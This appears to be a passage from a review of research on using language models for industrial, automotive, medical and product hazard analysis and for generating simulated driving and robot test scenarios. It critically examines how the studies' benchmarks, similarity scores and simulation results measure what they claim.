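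Both results can hold because two rows can share nearly all their words but describe different physics. For example, an expert might write that pressure in a reactor rises because the outlet valve fails closed, and that the vessel may rupture. A model might write the same sentence with "open" in place of "closed", which would be wrong because an open outlet lets pressure out. Worksheets for the same plant also repeat the same guidewords, equipment names and stock phrases, so even a poor worksheet would look a lot like a good one. A similarity of 86% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a deliberately bad worksheet would score.

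A study of radiotherapy incidents found the same weakness in text similarity scores. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, asked four models to explain the causes of 19 published incidents and compared the answers with reports by a national expert panel. The average similarity of the full texts ranged only from 0.79 to 0.83, with no significant difference between models. But medical physicists found fabricated or unsupported information in 11% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 61% of those from OpenAI's o3. The fabrications were mostly minor and barely affected the similarity scores.

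The validity figures from Lee and colleagues are probably a better measure of how useful the worksheets are. They would be too harsh if "valid" meant agreeing with the expert worksheet, because correct scenarios that the experts missed would count as invalid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If its valid share was within the reported range, about 7 to 13 of them were sound, and an engineer would have had to find and discard more than 20 others. Generating a worksheet with Llama cost about one cent, so the main expense is the time people spend reading.

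Lee and colleagues also found that the models' safeguards relied heavily on procedures. Typical procedural safeguards include having an operator check a gauge or follow a shutdown checklist. Unlike a relief valve, which opens automatically, these work only if someone carries them out. A worksheet can therefore include the right deviation but only weak safeguards against it.

### Two hundred rows in twenty minutes

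Liang and Sin, in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report a workflow at the Technical University of Denmark that writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. Elhosary and Moselhi, in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in HAZOP Studies and Reports*, estimate that a human study of a typical chemical process takes one to eight weeks. The two times aren't directly comparable, because a human team spends those weeks debating which causes are credible and whether the protections are good enough, and the 200 generated rows still need that discussion. At five minutes a row, it would take nearly 17 hours. If the rows were no better than those in the study by Lee and colleagues, the team would keep between 38 and 74 of them.

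Liang and Sin had few industrial worksheets to use as a reference, so they compared models and workflows with each other and asked experts for a qualitative assessment. Completeness is hard to quantify without a reference list, but rows also aren't penalised for being absent from one.

Two papers for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026 also relied on engineers' judgement. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) applied HAZOP to a portable system for producing drinking water. They split the task into several prompts, included worked examples and asked the model to reason in steps. Experts on the system then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared a model's hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with those of experienced engineers. She found both strengths and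 limitations, and sees the models as an aid to documentation and knowledge transfer rather than a replacement for engineers. Neither paper's conclusion establishes how many real hazards the model would add to a finished analysis.

Elhosary and Moselhi propose a different shortcut, filling in the worksheet from old HAZOP reports before the team meets. They used a program that groups similar texts to sort 1,574 recorded causes from an oil pumping station into 13 topics. One topic, valve errors and failures, accounts for 754 of the records. They checked the topics against the main causes of accidents named in the literature. A team that starts from such a worksheet will be reminded of valves, which is sensible at a pumping station. But the worksheet will omit any cause that earlier teams never recorded, and a check against well-known causes is unlikely to reveal the omission.

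### Better than a plain prompt, less complete than experts

The process around the model may account for much of the difference between a poor hazard list and a usable one. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a tool that Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, built for places such as factories where people and robots share a workspace. An engineer writes a short description of the system, and the model turns it into requirements. The model suggests hazards only after the engineer has corrected these requirements, and it is guided by categories from safety standards. The engineer then removes duplicates and irrelevant items, and the tool proposes ratings for severity, exposure, probability of occurrence and the chance of avoiding harm.

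A companion text with the same title, *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, adds that the workflow retrieves information from safety documents. In a limited test on collaborative manufacturing, the workflow produced hazards that were better in quality and organisation than an off-the-shelf model's, and it took less expert effort than traditional workshops. Its results were still less complete than those of experts working alone.

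This is useful evidence against replacing a workshop with the tool. It is less informative for a company that would use the tool after a workshop, because comparing overall completeness doesn't measure what the tool would add to the workshop's findings.

The checkpoints make the output easier to review, but they also keep it close to a description that the engineer has approved, so it can repeat the engineer's omissions. If the engineer forgets that cleaners enter the robot's workspace at night, the requirements will probably omit them, and the model will be less likely to suggest a hazard involving them.

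### Thirteen experts on hammers and fire extinguishers

For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to list the ways six ordinary products could fail or injure someone, score the risks and propose remedies. The study used no reference list. Thirteen product-safety professionals returned 24 assessments covering five of the products: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds and dry-erase boards.

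The lists did fairly well. About 79% of the assessments rated their completeness good or better, and 71% rated their correctness good or better. One expert was pleased that the list for dry-erase boards included the markers, a less obvious source of trouble. Another pointed out that the list for fire extinguishers omitted the pressure vessel, which is so critical that outside inspectors test it regularly. The risk scores did worse, and about 70% of the ratings for likelihood were only fair or poor.

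Experts who rate a list directly can give credit for a hazard that no reference contains, but their completeness ratings depend on which hazards they can think of. The reviewer of the fire extinguisher list noticed the missing pressure vessel because he or she knew about pressure vessels. If ChatGPT and the reviewer had both overlooked a hazard, the reviewer would have had no reason to lower the score. High completeness ratings are therefore weak evidence that the model and the reviewer have no blind spots in common.

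The choice of products further limits the result. Collier and colleagues picked them from a public recall database, so the products' main dangers were already documented. They also observed that ChatGPT's answers leaned towards well-publicised recalls. Complaints in customer reviews would be more useful for spotting a new problem, but ChatGPT could not look them up.

Of the 114 remedies that Collier and colleagues classified, 63 would eliminate the hazard by design, 17 would guard against it and 34 were warnings or training. Judged by type, this is a much better mix than a HAZOP worksheet full of procedural safeguards. But the experts considered many of the remedies impractical, such as a hammer with built-in eye protection, so a count by type is a poor measure of their quality.

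Collier and colleagues also gave the same prompts to GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each produced some useful failure modes that the others lacked, along with some invalid ones, and none covered everything. The researchers recommend combining several models, although they found merging the lists by hand extremely laborious.

### SAFARI: three thousand cases of one malfunction

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these benchmarks and covers the newest models. It contains 3,000 cases from industrial automotive hazard analyses under ISO 26262, which certified engineers wrote in workshops. For the benchmark, two engineers independently reviewed each case, agreeing about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled disagreements. Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases.

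All 3,000 cases involve the same malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force. The cases differ in the manoeuvre, road, weather, visibility, other road users, speeds and distances. For each case, the models received these details and three similar worked cases. They had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk, then rate exposure, severity and controllability. A fixed table converts these three ratings into the ASIL.

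Wu and colleagues used another model, Qwen3.6-Max, to mark the written answers against the experts' texts from 1 to 5, then rescaled the marks to between 0 and 1. On a sample of 180 outputs, the model's marks correlated strongly with those of certified engineers. Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two markers rank the outputs identically, was 0.81 for the logic of the hazardous event, 0.89 for physical consequences, 0.94 for the people at risk and 0.95 for safety goals. On answers from two Qwen models, marks from a second judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with the engineers' about equally well, so Qwen3.6-Max's bias towards its own model family probably doesn't explain Qwen's marks.

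On the first task, the models scored much higher for covering the people at risk than for the logic of the hazardous event, which includes the causal chain and how well it fits the scenario. Scores for people at risk were mostly above 0.9, and one model reached 1.0, but the best score for logic was 0.200. That is equivalent to 1.8 out of 5 if a mark of 1 becomes 0 and a mark of 5 becomes 1. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.598 for the whole task, with 0.197 for logic, 0.626 for consequences and 0.971 for people at risk.

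Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that the models generally do well at generating hazardous events and identifying who is at risk. The scores support the claim about who is at risk, although that task was easy because the input already specifies the other road user and whether there is a driver. The claim about hazardous events is hard to reconcile with the score of 0.2. Either the descriptions were much worse than Wu and colleagues suggest, or the measure was too strict.

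One of the published error cases suggests that strict marking contributed to the low scores. A car is travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind a vehicle doing 20 km/h. The experts wrote that the car unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill road and hits the vehicle ahead, while the model wrote that it unexpectedly accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. Wu and colleagues class this as an omission of context because the model left out the slope and the distance. But the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope. If the full record didn't either, a model could have included it only by luck. Quite different models also all scored close to 0.2 or below, which points to a common cause, perhaps in the reference texts or the marking.

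The judge's marks correlate with the engineers' marks, but a judge who gave every answer one mark less than the engineers did would still have a correlation of 1. Comparing the average marks would show whether the engineers also thought the event descriptions deserved less than 2 out of 5.

Wu and colleagues found that models often omitted bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic from their descriptions. These omissions still matter because the details determine whether a driver can recover, and many are potential triggering conditions. When a model leaves out a wet road that the input mentions, an engineer who reads only the model's summary may never think about braking distance.

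### Ratings that were often too low

The models did worse on the ratings. Wu and colleagues report that the best macro-F1 for the ASIL in SAFARI was 0.261, from GPT-5.5. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Suppose 70 of 100 cases need no integrity level and ten each belong to ASIL A, B and C. A program that always answers "no integrity level" is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.21 because it scores zero in three of the four categories.

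Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple set of rules for comparison. For controllability, the rules give one rating if the car has no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance, and another otherwise. They beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on this rating. For the ASIL as a whole, the rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18.

Controllability is hard to rate because it depends on several details at once. In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts judged this easily controllable and assigned ASIL B. The model judged it very hard to control, which raised the rating to ASIL D. The stopping formula given earlier for a mobile robot, with the same response time, acceleration and braking values, gives a stopping distance of about 29 metres at this speed. On those assumptions, the driver can stop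 about 4 metres short of the pedestrian or cyclist, as long as the brakes overcome the unwanted drive force. With half the braking force, as on a wet road, the car needs about 46 metres and doesn't stop in time.

In that example the model was too cautious, but underrating a hazard is more dangerous. When given only worked cases, the nine models together rated 14.9% of the cases that needed ASIL A, B or C as needing no integrity level. When Wu and colleagues also asked them to write out their reasoning before answering, the share rose to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A manufacturer that trusted such a rating would not derive the safety requirements that the standard demands.

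Asking for written reasoning also often raised plain accuracy. For Qwen3.5-122B, it rose from 24% to 53%, the best figure in the study. This is probably because many cases in the data need no integrity level, so a model that gives this answer more often is right more often but also misses more of the serious cases. Someone who chooses a prompt by accuracy alone could therefore pick the more dangerous one.

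### Malfunctions supplied and malfunctions found

SAFARI measures how well models describe and rate situations that engineers have already identified, not whether they can discover hazards. The input for each case includes the combination of circumstances, the malfunction and the vehicle-level hazard, and the last two are the same in all 3,000 cases. A model could therefore get full marks even if it would never identify unintended drive force by itself.

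Some automotive tools start from a similar position. Raeisdanaei and colleagues describe one of them, LASAR, by Hillen and others. It takes driving situations from a catalogue and suggests severity, exposure and controllability ratings, with reasons. Engineers found it useful in a small case study.

In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) left more for the model to find, giving GPT-4 only general instructions for the analysis and a description of a function that steers a car around obstacles without human supervision. They chose this function because less had been published about it than about automatic braking, so the model's training data was less likely to include a finished analysis. GPT-4 listed malfunctions, invented 20 road layouts, combined the two into hazardous events, rated their severity and wrote safety goals. The process took less than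 a day, and nobody corrected the model during it.

This is much closer to a test of discovery, but only members of the research team evaluated the results. They considered the output a reasonable "version zero" for engineers to expand. The last step may also filter out unusual hazards. GPT-4 sorted the events into four groups and picked the five most representative in each, and an odd event that nobody had thought of is unlikely to be representative. Engineers looking for gaps in their own list would do better to read the events this step discards.

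### Asking experts about the unmatched rows

Scoring a model against a reference list gives it no credit for hazards missing from the list. Researchers can learn more by having experts rate the model's items that match nothing on the list. A few have done this, mostly in fields close to HAZOP and HARA.

Wang and colleagues scored the same radiotherapy answers in both ways. The physicists counted how many of each model's suggested causes appeared in the expert panel's report, and then how many were correct in their own judgement:

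| Model | Causes that were in the report | Causes judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 88% |
| Grok 3 | 61% | 82% |
| o3 | 66% | 77% |

If all the matching causes were also correct, about 22 of every 100 causes suggested by Gemini were correct but absent from the report. These causes may be unimportant, since a published report leaves out causes that its writers consider minor or obvious. The models were also explaining past incidents from descriptions that contained clues, which is easier than predicting incidents.

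In one of the 19 cases, a model declined to give any root causes, while the other three models produced explanations. Declining was correct, but the model failed every measure because the scoring had no way to credit a refusal. When the experts looked at the case again, they confirmed that it was a routine alert during treatment, with no harm and no failure in the workflow.

In *Beyond Words*, Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues (2024) designed their study to allow for errors in the reference. They took short descriptions of computer systems from security analyses that an Italian company had completed for its clients. Models and human experts looked for threats and weaknesses in these descriptions. If three senior reviewers agreed that the original analysis had missed a risk, they could add it to the reference, and it then counted as a correct answer.

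| Analyst | Precision | Recall | Analyses that added an accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 89% | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 83% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 47% | 100% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 49% | 92% | 37% |

The model fine-tuned on the company's past analyses had the highest precision but added no risks. It had apparently learned to write what the company's analysts would write. GPT-3.5 with retrieval, which could consult security rules and standards, added accepted risks in two thirds of its analyses. The fine-tuned model would rank first on a benchmark that used precision or F1 against the reference, but it would be the worst choice for someone looking for risks the analysts missed.

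More than half of what GPT-3.5 with retrieval reported was wrong, even after the reviewers had accepted its new risks. The two human experts added no new risks, but they had only three and five years of experience, while the reviewers had between 15 and 45, so a more senior analyst might have extended the list too. The reviewers also rated none of the human analyses as actionable, which suggests that the experts wrote very brief answers, and a longer answer has more chances to include something new. The study covered only security risks and used models from 2023 and early 2024.

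In their study of radiotherapy planning, Nair and colleagues counted only failures missing from two earlier expert analyses, which had listed 68 and 290 possible failures. Team members with at least three years' experience of the system prompted four models however they liked and collected 190 candidates. They rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, and kept 79 as new. Three of these exceeded an earlier study's threshold for high risk, and all three concerned confusion about who is responsible for checking a treatment plan.

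How new these items were depends partly on what counts as a separate item. In the top item, a user skips a quality check, assuming that the software or a colleague has done it. An earlier analysis had listed a quality check missed because of too much trust in automation. Nair and colleagues count the two separately because the causes differ, but a stricter reader might merge them. Two groups of clinical users in South Africa agreed that unclear responsibility could lead to complacency, but said their own procedures made a missed check unlikely.

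The models were much less help in deciding which of the 79 new failures mattered. Their average risk score was 110, compared with 36 from the experts. When two of the failures were compared, the models agreed with the experts on which was riskier only slightly more often than chance (0.53, where 0.5 is chance), so the team could not have found the three serious ones by reading just the top of the models' list.

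## Driving and robot scenarios run in simulation

The benchmark studies relied on experts or a second model to judge whether a hazard was real. For cars and robots, researchers can also build the dangerous scene in a simulator and see whether the automated system fails in it. The language model then has to supply more than a worksheet row such as "an oncoming car drifts across the centreline", because the simulator needs a road, starting positions, speeds and a rule for deciding whether the run went wrong.

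### One crash report, from text to test

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) turns US crash investigations from a government database of 2,538 detailed cases into simulated tests. In case 128697, a Volkswagen New Beetle was travelling west on a two-lane road on a dry, cloudy day. The driver of an oncoming Chevrolet reportedly fell asleep, drifted left over the centreline and hit the front of the Volkswagen. A helicopter took the Volkswagen's 22-year-old driver to a trauma centre.

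Other pipelines start from different texts. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes one by Danso and Büker that starts from a written ODD. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026) link simulated scenes to the hazards and safety goals of a HARA, so that engineers can trace a test back to the goal it checks. The source affects what the tests can reveal, because a crash report describes a real event that the developers may never have considered, while an ODD or a HARA contains only what its writers thought of.

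Safa and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the text of the crash report, its sketch and the relevant California traffic rules. The model filled in a short form with fixed headings for the environment, the road, the vehicles and the traffic rule involved. It did not write simulator code, because models that do so often make syntax errors or add details that are not in the report. For case 128697, the entries include cloudy weather, daytime, a straight road and a broken line. The form gives positions only in relative terms, such as "in front" or "opposite direction". The model then compared the entries with the report and corrected any that did not fit.

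The form has no heading for the road surface or a driver's state, so it omits the dry asphalt and the sleeping driver. Little is lost here, because a car on the wrong side of the road endangers the Volkswagen in much the same way whatever the reason. But if the car had slid on black ice, the form would have omitted the triggering condition.

An ordinary program then translates the form into Scenic, a language for describing scenes in which a quantity can be a range instead of a single number. The program turns "cloudy" and "daytime" into a fixed setting for an overcast noon, and uses "straight two-lane road" to select one of the simulator's ready-made maps. When the report omits a detail, the program fills in a default. The summary of case 128697 gives no speed, so the program uses its default of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), which is slow for a crash that led to a helicopter flight. The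 program can widen that to a range of 8 to 12 metres per second, but the range is still centred on the default rather than on data from the crash.

Engineers call a scenario functional when it is described in words, logical when its parameters have ranges, and concrete when every parameter has a value. The sleeping driver's crash began as a functional scenario and is now a logical one. The simulator makes it concrete by picking values from the ranges. The scenario runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where Autoware, an open-source driving system, controls one of the cars.

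During each run, a monitor checks 11 California traffic rules, including those on stopping, speed, lane keeping and distance to the car ahead. In some pipelines, the language model also writes the pass criteria. In *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026), GPT-4o turns the requirements for emergency braking into starting conditions and pass criteria, such as a minimum braking force, no collision and a final speed. This saves work, but a mistake in the criteria can let a faulty system pass, so an engineer should check them at least as carefully as the scenes.

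The last stage is to vary the scene and run it again. Safa and colleagues generated 2,000 versions of each scenario with different speeds, positions and surroundings. *LeGEND* uses two language models to turn accident reports into logical scenarios, then uses a conventional algorithm to search them for parameter values that produce critical cases. It ran this search on Baidu's Apollo driving system.

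### A faithful copy is not a new hazard

Safa and colleagues compared the model's forms with human-written forms for 50 cases. The model's entries were all correct for the environment and the road, 98% correct for traffic rules and 97% correct for vehicles. Most errors came from ambiguous arrows in the sketches and from legal wording that is hard to turn into a precise rule. Two assessors also judged how well 20 of the simulated scenes matched the original crashes. For one of the straight-road scenarios and one of the intersections, more than 80% of their ratings were full matches.

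The model did well at reading reports, but the tests measured how little it added to its source, so the results are not evidence that it can find what an analyst missed. Any new hazard in the tests came from the crash investigators' reports. The pipeline could still help a development team that has never read those 2,538 reports.

Safa and colleagues also report that the scenarios consistently triggered the intended violations, such as crossing into the opposite lane or running a red light. Across six scenarios, the reference count was 13 broken rules, and the two assessors counted 13 and 11. But some of these violations are written into the scenario. In one at a T-junction, a vehicle's brakes fail and it has to enter the junction, as in the original crash. A violation that the test forces does not reveal a weakness in Autoware. The failures that the reviewers had not expected are more interesting.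 Safa and colleagues attribute these partly to faults in controlling the car, but do not report how many there were.

*Txt2Sce* (2025), which also tests Autoware, converts written reports into OpenSCENARIO, a common file format for driving scenes, and alters them to produce 4,373 files from 33 starting points. It goes further by comparing Autoware's unexpected behaviour with the system's source code, which revealed specific defects in the code and design. These defects are stronger evidence than a crash alone, because programmers can inspect them without having to trust the simulator's physics.

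### The York robot and its two models

Hodge and colleagues at the University of York wanted to find failures without starting from a known crash. They tested a simulated robot in a round room with numbered tiles along the wall. The robot has to visit the tiles in ascending order without hitting the obstacles on the floor. It senses its surroundings with seven laser beams, none of which point backwards. It learned the task by trial and error in randomly arranged rooms with five fixed and five movable obstacles, all the same size. A test room has the same five fixed obstacles and can have up to ten others, each up to three times as large, and up to 20 tiles.

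Two language models design the rooms, and both are small enough to run on a laptop. The generator, Qwen3-Coder 30B, receives descriptions of the room, the robot and the rules, and writes four rooms at a time as lists of coordinates, each with a short explanation of why it should be hard. The second model, Nemotron 3 33B, criticises each room, and the generator revises it. Hodge and colleagues chose two different models because Qwen showed confirmation bias when it criticised its own work. Ordinary software checks the format before the room goes into the simulator, which the team built with the Unity game engine.

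The robot attempts each room 50 times, because its choices are partly random. A run ends when it reaches the highest tile, touches a wrong one or uses up 5,000 steps. The software treats a room as worth pursuing if any of these is true:

- The robot succeeds in 45 or fewer of the 50 runs.
- It has more than 24 collisions over the 50 runs.
- It visits less than three quarters of the tiles on average.

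If so, the generator writes variations of that room. Otherwise, it receives short descriptions of recent rooms and has to propose a different kind of difficulty. Small models can handle only short prompts, so the prompt includes only the most recent descriptions, and the generator may repeat an idea it used much earlier.

For comparison, Hodge and colleagues used two random generators, one placing 1 to 10 obstacles and the other 5 to 10. Each of the three methods produced 512 rooms, in which the robot made a total of 25,600 runs per method. The robot succeeded in roughly 80% of its runs in random rooms. In the rooms the language models designed, it succeeded less often, collided more, and took paths that were longer and varied more in length. The random generators also produced some very hard rooms, but only by chance.

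Hodge and colleagues describe the three rooms with the lowest reward and the one with the highest. Since every run ends in success, a time-out or a wrong tile, the number of successes follows from the other two:

| Generator's description of the room | Average reward | Successes in 50 runs | Collisions | Time-outs | Wrong tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cluster near the start, thinned to leave a corridor | −105.8 | 28 | 89 | 15 | 7 |
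| Dense cluster near the start | −42.9 | 43 | 144 | 2 | 5 |
| Fewer obstacles near the centre | −40.2 | 36 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Obstacles blocking the most direct routes | 19.6 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rooms suggest a plausible triggering condition, a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. Hodge and colleagues propose finding such conditions by grouping the rooms with poor results and looking for themes their descriptions share. However, the descriptions are an unreliable guide to which rooms are hard for the robot. The room with the blocked routes sounds difficult, but the robot completed every run there without touching anything. Thinning the cluster in the second room was supposed to make it easier, and collisions did fall from 144 to 89, but successes also fell, from 43 to 28. An engineer would have to examine the layout and the robot's movements to learn why,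 but Hodge and colleagues did not keep the detailed logs because the files took up too much disk space.

### More difficult rooms, or just fuller ones?

The models usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allow. A robot with more tiles to visit and more obstacles in its way has more chances to fail, even if the obstacles are placed at random. Neither random generator controls for this. The one with 5 to 10 obstacles averages 7.5 if it picks each number equally often, and its rooms can have 1 to 20 tiles. A third baseline, with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles in random positions, would show how much the models' choice of positions contributed to the failures.

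The positions may matter, since the models arranged obstacles in circles, T-shapes, arcs and diamonds, which random placement would seldom produce. But without the extra baseline, the higher failure rate is better evidence that crowded rooms are hard than that a language model can identify what makes them hard.

The robot failed more often in the models' rooms, but its typical reward there was higher. This puzzled Hodge and colleagues, who suggest that the generator sometimes made a hard room too easy when revising it. The number of tiles may also explain the result, and more simply. The robot earns one point for each correct tile, so it can collect 20 points in a room with 20 tiles but only about 10 in an average random room. It can therefore earn more even if it fails more often.

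Some generated rooms contained more than the 10 obstacles the rules allowed. A failure in such a room lies outside the conditions the robot should handle, and Hodge and colleagues propose a software check to catch these cases. The rules in the prompt did prevent some errors. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the room, the generator made obstacles larger than allowed, and when they removed the description of the robot, it placed an obstacle on the robot's starting point.

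They also acknowledge that simulation differs from reality, that they have no absolute measure of coverage and that the models produced a narrower range of layouts than random placement did. They recommend using random rooms for breadth and the models for difficult cases. That seems sensible, especially as random rooms take almost no effort to generate. The study covers one robot among stationary obstacles and doesn't compare the models with a conventional search algorithm or a human engineer. An engineer asked to trap this robot would probably have surrounded its starting point with obstacles within a few minutes.

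### PlannerForge: requests in plain language

*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tests motion planners, the parts of driving systems that choose a car's path and speed. A user types a request for, say, a Munich intersection with light traffic and a turning truck. A language model extracts the place, road types, amount of traffic, mix of vehicles and duration. The software then downloads the real road layout from OpenStreetMap, fills it with traffic using the SUMO simulator and has the planner drive one of the vehicles.

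Gao and colleagues compared PlannerForge with Scenario Factory 2.0, a rule-based tool, on 200 requests across 50 cities. PlannerForge produced 193 scenarios that ran, against 144 for Scenario Factory, and the planner collided in 20.0% of them, against 6.1%. However, the two tools received different information. PlannerForge got the full request, including the vehicles and traffic, while Scenario Factory got only the name of the city because it cannot use the rest. Some of the additional collisions may therefore come from people asking for harder traffic rather than from hazards the model introduced, although being able to follow such requests is still an advantage.

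They also tested how well the models could edit existing scenes by changing a vehicle's route, driving style or goal, or by adding and removing vehicles. Between 94.8% and 100% of the edited scenes were physically possible, against 31.0% for an earlier tool in which the language model writes the coordinates directly. The difference comes mostly from the software around the model, because PlannerForge sends most edits through SUMO, which calculates how the vehicles can move, while the earlier tool has no such check. All 200 of the earlier tool's scenes ran in the planner, so a scene that runs without an error can still contain a car that turns or accelerates in a way no real car could.

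When Gao and colleagues connected all the stages, 165 of 200 requests completed every stage with a commercial model, Qwen3.6-plus, and 156 did with a smaller open model. Most failures occurred when the models selected or edited scenarios. This success rate is probably good enough for a company with thousands of requests, provided the software reports the failures rather than silently replacing them with easier scenes.

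### Corner cases from photographs and video

*Multimodal Large Language Model Driven Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes OmniTester, one of two related systems that researchers at Tsinghua University built that year. OmniTester takes a request such as "Generate 5 scenarios with a fork", writes a description of each scene and builds the roads and vehicle routes. A second model checks whether the result fits the request and sends it back with reasons if it doesn't. If the traffic simulator SUMO cannot connect a route, its error message also goes back to the generating model.

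The other system, AutoScenario, starts from crash reports, photographs or video. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Corner Case Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Large Language Model*, aim to keep the risky element of the original, such as traffic cones in the lane, and vary the rest. The system produced a usable scene in 87% of general cases but only 60% of cases with construction zones. Many failures were clerical errors, such as a vehicle name the model had written twice in a row.

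A driving system that itself uses a language model crashed in five of 25 AutoScenario scenes (20%) and two of 25 scenes with randomly placed traffic (8%). With so few runs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about four times in ten. The other vehicles also followed a model trained on driving data in AutoScenario's scenes, but a standard formula for keeping distance in the random ones. So even a reliable difference wouldn't show that AutoScenario had chosen better starting positions.

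The diversity measure was how much the scenes varied in features such as the number of lanes, the length of the route and the distance between vehicles. Intersections, for example, averaged 11 lanes with a standard deviation of 3. A system that generates roads with 8, 11 and 14 lanes scores well on this measure even if the same thing goes wrong on all of them.

The rest of the field has similar gaps in what it measures. Gao and colleagues point out that, according to recent surveys, most papers deal with generating scenarios rather than the rest of the testing process. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also covers scene analysis, in which models use driving video to detect risks, describe dangerous events or suggest what to do. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites the water-heater study and other hazard analyses alongside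 scenario generators. Hazard analysis and scenario generation would fit together well, since the first supplies hazards and the second can test them, but their usual scores are hard to combine. Hazard lists are scored on agreement with experts, and scenario generators on whether their files run, match the request and cause crashes. None of these scores measures whether the engineers had already listed the condition.

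### Values, combinations and kinds

When researchers call a generated scenario new, they can mean quite different things. The sleeping driver's crash gives an example of each:

- **A new value of a known parameter:** the oncoming car crosses the line at 90 km/h instead of 36 km/h.
- **A new combination of known conditions:** it crosses the line at night, on a wet road, while a cyclist is riding along the edge.
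- **A new kind of condition:** the developers have always assumed that oncoming traffic stays on its own side, and a car that crosses the line is missing from their list altogether.

The last example, a drifting car, would be a new kind of condition only if the team had never considered one. If the team had already tested a drifting car at a lower speed, the example would only add a new value. So researchers who want to claim a new kind of condition need to state what was already on their list of conditions.

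| System | What it varies | What the tests show |
|---|---|---|
| Safa and colleagues | Speed, position and surroundings within a reported crash | New values and some new combinations |
| York framework | Position and size of obstacles, number and order of tiles | New values and new combinations |
| PlannerForge | City, roads, traffic, driving style and goals | Mostly new combinations |
| AutoScenario | Roads, vehicles and objects around a recorded risk | Mostly new combinations |

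New values are useful because a system may work at one speed and fail at another, but a random number generator can produce them too. A short program could also list all the simple combinations, since twenty conditions that can each be present or absent make only 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A language model may still save time by picking only the combinations that make sense, such as ice with low temperatures. To show this, a study would have to compare the model with a program that tries combinations systematically, giving both the same number of simulation runs.

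A language model's broad knowledge might help most in finding new kinds of condition, but none of these four studies tests for them against an existing hazard list. The file formats make new kinds hard to express, because the restrictions that prevent nonsensical output also prevent the model from describing anything the engineers left out of the format. A room in the York study consists of obstacles, tiles and a starting point, so the model had no way to include a slippery floor. Safa and colleagues let their model create a new entry when nothing in the form fits, but the next program must still be able to build it.

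Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has a simulator with far fewer restrictions of this kind. According to the company's announcement, *The Waymo World Model* (2026), the simulator generates camera images and matching laser measurements instead of assembling a scene from ready-made objects. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can control the simulated car's driving, rearrange the road and other traffic, or describe a scene in words. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

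Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and the company says its simulator lets it explore situations they never encountered. The simulator could get around formats that have no place for an unusual object, but someone still has to think of the object. If an engineer types "elephant", the simulator only draws a condition the engineer came up with. A language model could write the prompts, but Waymo's announcement doesn't describe a test of this. It also doesn't report how often the driving system failed in these scenes or whether the failures led to changes in the car.

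### What a simulated crash proves

A crash in simulation shows that this version of the system fails in this scene, in this simulator. Engineers can repeat the run, change one detail at a time and check whether a repair works. A crash can also show more firmly than an expert's rating that a suggested condition matters. For example, if a planner repeatedly hits a turning truck, its developers can no longer dismiss the truck as a theoretical problem.

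A simulated crash doesn't show that the scene is realistic. Starting from a crash report helps, because a sleeping driver can certainly cross the centreline. But the program fills in the speed, the vehicles and the map, so the simulated crash may differ from the real one in details that determine whether the other car can escape. In PlannerForge, the other vehicles follow fixed paths without reacting to the car under test. If that car slows down, a vehicle behind it may drive into it where a human driver would have braked. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, and some of their collisions might therefore not happen in real traffic.

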